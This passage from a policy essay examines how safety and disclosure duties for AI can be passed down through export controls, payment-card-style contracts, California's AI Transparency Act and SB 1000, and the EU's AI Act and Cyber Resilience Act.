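Export controls are also easier to enforce on chips than they would be on a framework, because only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips and nobody can download a copy of one. BIS can concentrate on those manufacturers and the largest data centres. A duty attached to PyTorch would apply to far more people, most of them unknown to BIS.

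### Reach, retaliation and substitution

Critics object that the direct product rule makes companies in Taiwan or the Netherlands follow laws that voters there had no say in. Obeying US controls may also get a company in trouble in another country. China's conditions for approving Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such conditions may conflict with US controls.

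A safety duty could exempt developers in countries with an equivalent testing law, which might encourage more governments to pass one. BIS makes a similar exception for some foreign-made chipmaking equipment with US parts. Its strictest limit on US content doesn't apply if the exporting country has its own export controls on the equipment, as Japan has had since 2023 and the Netherlands since 2024.

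Other countries can also retaliate. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a cycle in which China answered US chip controls by restricting more and more critical minerals. China's October 2025 controls covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, a method much like that of the United States. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* explains that China delayed those controls in return for a one-year suspension of a US rule that extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies.

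A safety duty that applied equally to American and foreign developers would look less like an attack on China. But China might still object to letting US officials inspect its companies' test results, and the recent history of these export controls gives it reason to suspect their purpose.

The third objection is that controls encourage foreign companies to develop substitutes, after which the United States has no leverage. Supporters reply that China was already trying to replace US chips, having set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030. The Congressional Research Service reports both arguments but doesn't settle how much difference the controls made, and nobody can observe what China would have spent without them.

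A duty should give companies less reason to switch than a ban does, because they can keep the technology by complying. In the earlier invented example, a developer would rather spend $20 million on safety tests than $200 million on replacing CUDA. But a foreign developer must also consider the risk that the US government will later cut it off, as it briefly did to users of chip-design software. If the developer sees a 10% chance of this and expects it to cost $500 million, the risk adds $50 million to the expected cost of staying. The developer would then switch to any substitute that cost less than $70 million.

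## Safety duties already passed down by contract

Shops, payment processors and software companies already accept security and disclosure duties by contract from the businesses above them. The longest-running example is payment cards, where the card companies built their system without a law requiring it. More recently, California and the European Union have passed laws that create similar arrangements for AI and other software.

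### How a card network reaches a shop

Any shop that accepts Visa or Mastercard has promised to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), though it may never have signed a contract with either company. The large card companies first issued the standard in 2004, and a council they founded in 2006 now maintains it. Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers, limiting which staff can see them and testing systems regularly.

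Card networks pass the duty to merchants through acquirers, the banks that process merchants' payments. The network's rules make each acquirer responsible for its merchants' compliance, so the acquirer writes the standard into its contract with each merchant. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network fines the acquirer, which recovers the money from the merchant under their contract. Without that clause, the acquirer would have to pay the fine itself. People who redistribute models on Hugging Face have no comparable reason to pass on a model's licence.

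The amount of checking depends on the merchant's size. Visa requires a yearly on-site assessment from merchants that handle more than 6 million Visa payments a year, while most small shops only fill in a questionnaire. Safety duties could similarly be much heavier for OpenAI than for a student. But the merchant chooses and pays its own assessor, who may lose the client by being too strict.

The networks can also cut a company off. In June 2005 Mastercard announced that intruders at the payment processor CardSystems had exposed up to 40 million card accounts. CardSystems had passed an assessment the year before. Visa and American Express said they would no longer let it process their payments, and another company soon bought it.

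Fines are more common, and a merchant can find them hard to contest even when their legal basis is doubtful. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers about $13.3 million, and Genesco had to cover the cost. It sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unenforceable penalties, but the companies settled. An acquirer can usually deduct a fine from the card payments it owes a merchant, so a merchant that disputes the fine has to sue to get the money back. The PyTorch Foundation doesn't handle its users' money, so it would have to sue to collect any fine.

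### Whether the card standard works

Even with fines and assessments, many companies don't stay compliant. Verizon, which sells security assessments, measured how many organisations still met every requirement when its assessors checked them between yearly validations. The share was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These figures are old, and the measure is strict because a company that misses one control out of hundreds counts as a failure. But they suggest that many companies prepare for the assessment and then relax. A developer could do the same with a yearly safety audit.

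Verizon also reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when breached. This is unlikely to be chance. If 28% of companies were compliant and compliance did not affect the risk of a breach, the probability that ten breached companies were all non-compliant would be 0.72^10, or about 4%.

But Verizon's finding is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches. The investigators already knew that an attack had succeeded, and a successful attack often reveals a control that wasn't working. If a breach is treated as proof of non-compliance, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. The payment processor Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008 and disclosed an enormous breach the following January. Visa then removed it from the list of compliant companies. Target passed in September 2013, about two months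 before thieves began copying 40 million card numbers from its tills.

The card networks had clearer success with a rule that required no assessment. In October 2015 they changed who paid for counterfeit-card fraud in the United States. If a shop hadn't installed a terminal that read chips, its side of the transaction generally bore the loss. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at merchants that had upgraded. Some criminals moved to online fraud, where chips don't help, so total fraud fell by less. An owner of AI software could likewise make developers pay for accidents that a standard test would have caught. But the owner would have to prove what caused each accident, which is much harder than checking whether a terminal reads chips.

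### California's disclosure duty

California's AI Transparency Act put a flow-down clause into law. It requires developers of generative AI systems to embed a hidden record in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The record identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation. The Act doesn't require one in text, so the letters to patients are exempt.

Under the original wording, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces, a developer that licensed its system had to "require by contract" that the licensee keep the system's ability to add this record. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

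The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amending law, delayed the start of these rules from January to 2 August 2026. On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed another amendment, SB 1000, which removed both the contract requirement and compulsory revocation. The new version applied immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Compulsory revocation was therefore law for less than two months, too short a time to show whether it worked.

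### The argument over revocation

Earlier drafts of SB 1000 kept compulsory revocation and cut the deadline to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs jointly objected that open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable. They added that revocation was unnecessary because the law already covered anyone who modified and deployed an AI system. They preferred the approach in an EU code of practice, under which open-source developers need only tell downstream users about good practice in their documentation.

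In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) replied that the widely used AI systems aren't open source. He added that permissive licences let a distributor add terms, and that the GPL already ends when someone violates it. Both points are correct, but they don't fully answer the coalition. A model with an added revocation clause would no longer be available on ordinary MIT terms. And where the GPL conflicts with another legal duty, Kühn himself reads it as requiring everyone in the chain to stop distributing the software, an outcome open-source developers don't want.

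WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, argued that a developer's own compliance "protects no one" once a licensee has removed the disclosure function. It said revoking the licence was then the only way to stop the licensee. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the law to address licensees directly instead of leaving developers to police them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

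The final law gives each side something. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) has published, sets out this procedure:

1. A developer that licenses its system tells the licensee about the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report which it did.
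4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the developer informs the state's Attorney General.

A developer with an irrevocable licence can choose the notice. The Attorney General may then not hear of the problem for a week (72 + 96 = 168 hours). The licensee's duty now comes directly from the statute, so it no longer depends on the licence's wording or on whether copyright protects the model's weights.

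### What the California law leaves uncertain

Developers don't have to monitor their licensees, so the procedure starts only if they learn of a violation. Someone who downloads a model anonymously can't be identified, so they will probably never receive a notice. The Build, an engineering blog, concluded from an August draft that the licensing rules would require almost nothing of people who publish weights under a permissive licence. The final version requires a little more, because developers must tell licensees about their duties, but a paragraph in the model's documentation might satisfy this requirement.

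The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a developer is in violation counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million. That may be enough to make a company add a hidden record to its images, but it wouldn't be enough to enforce the $20 million safety duty in the earlier example. A developer could ignore that duty for almost 11 years before the fines added up to the cost of complying.

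SB 1000 also extended the Act from systems with more than a million monthly users to any system that the public in California can use. The Build pointed out that the Act could now apply to one person who modifies an image model and posts it online. The law lets developers direct users to somebody else's tool for reading the hidden records, which reduces the burden.

From 1 January 2027, websites that host models will also have a duty not to knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This gives Hugging Face a legal reason to make the kind of check it could already make before accepting an upload. The Build warns that websites may use crude filters or block Californians, since checking each model would be expensive.

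### How open-weight developers handle the duty

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, can comply easily when it runs a model itself. Its *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* (2026) explains that the company's servers calculate a digital fingerprint of each finished image, put the fingerprint in a signed record with the model's name and the time, and attach the record to the file. The servers can also add an invisible watermark, which may survive if a website strips out the record.

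None of this happens automatically when other people run FLUX on their own computers. Black Forest Labs makes them responsible for any marking the law requires and doesn't let them use its signing certificate, so they have to set up their own signing system and obtain their own certificate. Black Forest Labs (2026) provides links to the relevant technical standard alongside its open-weight models, but these don't give users a working disclosure function.

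The Act requires disclosures only where they are "technically feasible", and how this applies to open weights is unclear. The Build estimated that a user could disable a model's watermarking in an afternoon. If a disclosure must be extremely hard to remove, publishing open weights may be unlawful. If the feasibility clause excuses developers who can't meet that standard, the duty may hardly apply to open weights.

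Some developers already go further in their own licences. According to the model's page on NVIDIA's site, users of one FLUX model must filter its outputs or review them by hand, and its developer, Black Forest Labs, may contact known users at random to check that they do. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* let it require customers to use filters and disclosure tools of its choice, and make customers cover its costs if someone sues over their images. Krea, another image-model developer, bans users from removing watermarks and requires content filters. These are positive duties, unlike most of the terms in RAIL licences. The random checks are a rare attempt to enforce such duties on open weights.

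Black Forest Labs opposed a law that would have forced it to revoke licences, while keeping strong powers over its own customers. These positions are compatible, since a company may want to decide for itself when to punish a customer. But a regulator that relied on these powers would depend on the company's willingness to use them.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that makes a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. To do so, it needs information about the parts it bought. Article 25 therefore requires the company and anyone who supplies a tool or component for the system to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

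Suppose EU law classed the letter-writing program as high-risk because it was part of a medical device. The ten-person company could then cite the law to demand test results from its model provider, whereas today it has to accept the provider's standard terms. Nvidia might also have to sign an agreement if CUDA counted as a tool used in the system. But the agreement wouldn't let Nvidia impose duties on the company, and it wouldn't require tests of systems outside the high-risk category.

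Article 25 exempts suppliers who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, so the suppliers of PyTorch and JAX don't need these agreements. The exemption makes sense because a foundation can't sign a contract with everyone who downloads its code. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, even open ones.

The AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on them. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties but must still have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

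A developer can lose the exemption by adding certain licence terms. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence doesn't qualify as open source if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, or requires separate permission from companies with many users. Llama's licence wouldn't qualify, because it requires such permission above 700 million monthly users. The Commission allowed narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights. A short RAIL licence might therefore qualify, although the Open Source Initiative would reject both it and Llama's. The Commission said much less about positive duties, so a developer who required its users to run safety tests would risk losing the exemption.

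There is almost no evidence yet of how the supplier agreements work. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even on the original timetable, companies would have had only four months' experience by December 2026. The separate EU rules on marking AI-generated content were due to start on 2 August, the same day as California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

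### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, puts most of the burden on whoever sells the finished product. Suppose a manufacturer sells a home security camera that uses PyTorch to recognise faces. The manufacturer must choose all components with due care, including free ones. It must also list them and fix security flaws throughout the camera's support period. If it finds a flaw in PyTorch, it must report the flaw to PyTorch's maintainers and share any fix it has written. These duties are the manufacturer's own, so it can't blame the foundation if it fails to meet them.

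The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation would probably qualify. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain serious problems, but regulators can't fine it. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties under the Act.

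Manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited flaws on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This arrangement avoids several problems with a safety condition in PyTorch's licence. The foundation doesn't have to change its terms, so nobody has a reason to fork PyTorch. A manufacturer that replaces PyTorch with another framework still has the same duties. The business that earns money from the product pays for the security work, some of which may improve the free component for everyone else.

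### Why each arrangement holds, or might not

| | Payment cards | California Act | AI Act agreements | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the duty | Card companies | State legislature | EU legislators; the parties settle the details | EU legislators |
| Who checks | Paid assessors, or the merchant itself | Nobody routinely; developers report violations they know about | The maker, then regulators | The manufacturer, sometimes an outside assessor, then regulators |
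| Who pays | Merchant | Developers and licensees | The parties decide | Manufacturer |
| Sanction | Fines through the bank, loss of card payments | $5,000 per violation; possible loss of the licence | Fines on the maker if its system doesn't comply | Fines, or withdrawal of the product from sale |
| Main source of pressure | Every payment passes through the network | Public enforcement | The maker needs information to sell its system | Access to the EU market |

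Nvidia could copy the most effective part of the card system by making cloud providers financially responsible for their customers' compliance, as acquirers are for merchants'. If a provider had to pay Nvidia whenever a developer renting its chips skipped a safety test, it would require the test in its contracts and check that developers ran it. But Amazon and Google have far more bargaining power against Nvidia than a typical bank has against Visa, and both make their own chips. The card companies also had a commercial reason to act, because fraud discourages people from using cards, whereas Nvidia loses little when a customer's model harms a third party.

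### Does a law make private leverage unnecessary?

These regimes can be read as showing that contract terms need a law behind them. Card companies relied on contract alone at first, but Nevada later passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to follow PCI DSS. California's Act gives a developer's notice an effect that copyright might not provide. The AI Act gives small companies information that they could never have obtained by negotiating. Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation to terms of use, which is consistent with this reading, since a legislature can supply the authority and penalties that licences often lack.

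The other reading is that a legislature able to write such a law can usually impose the duty directly. California first made developers put a term in their contracts, then imposed duties on licensees directly. Newsom also approved a ban on deleting digital watermarks the day he signed SB 1000 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks whether they use CUDA or TPUs. If that law works, a matching clause from Nvidia would add little except a second penalty.

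The second reading is more convincing for the largest developers, because a regulator can easily find them and a licence clause would give them a reason to switch to other software. Upstream companies are more useful for giving regulators information they wouldn't otherwise get. A law could require Nvidia or a cloud provider to report very large projects, as the cloud proposals would, without making either judge whether a customer had tested its model properly.

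The case for relying on a private company's leverage is stronger outside the lawmaker's territory. Visa can require the same security measures from shops in California, Brazil and Japan because it can refuse a payment anywhere. California would struggle to fine a developer in Shenzhen with no business in the state. Nvidia could write a safety duty for that developer into the CUDA licence, but it couldn't enforce it the way Visa does. A card terminal needs the network for every sale, whereas a downloaded copy of CUDA keeps running without Nvidia's approval.
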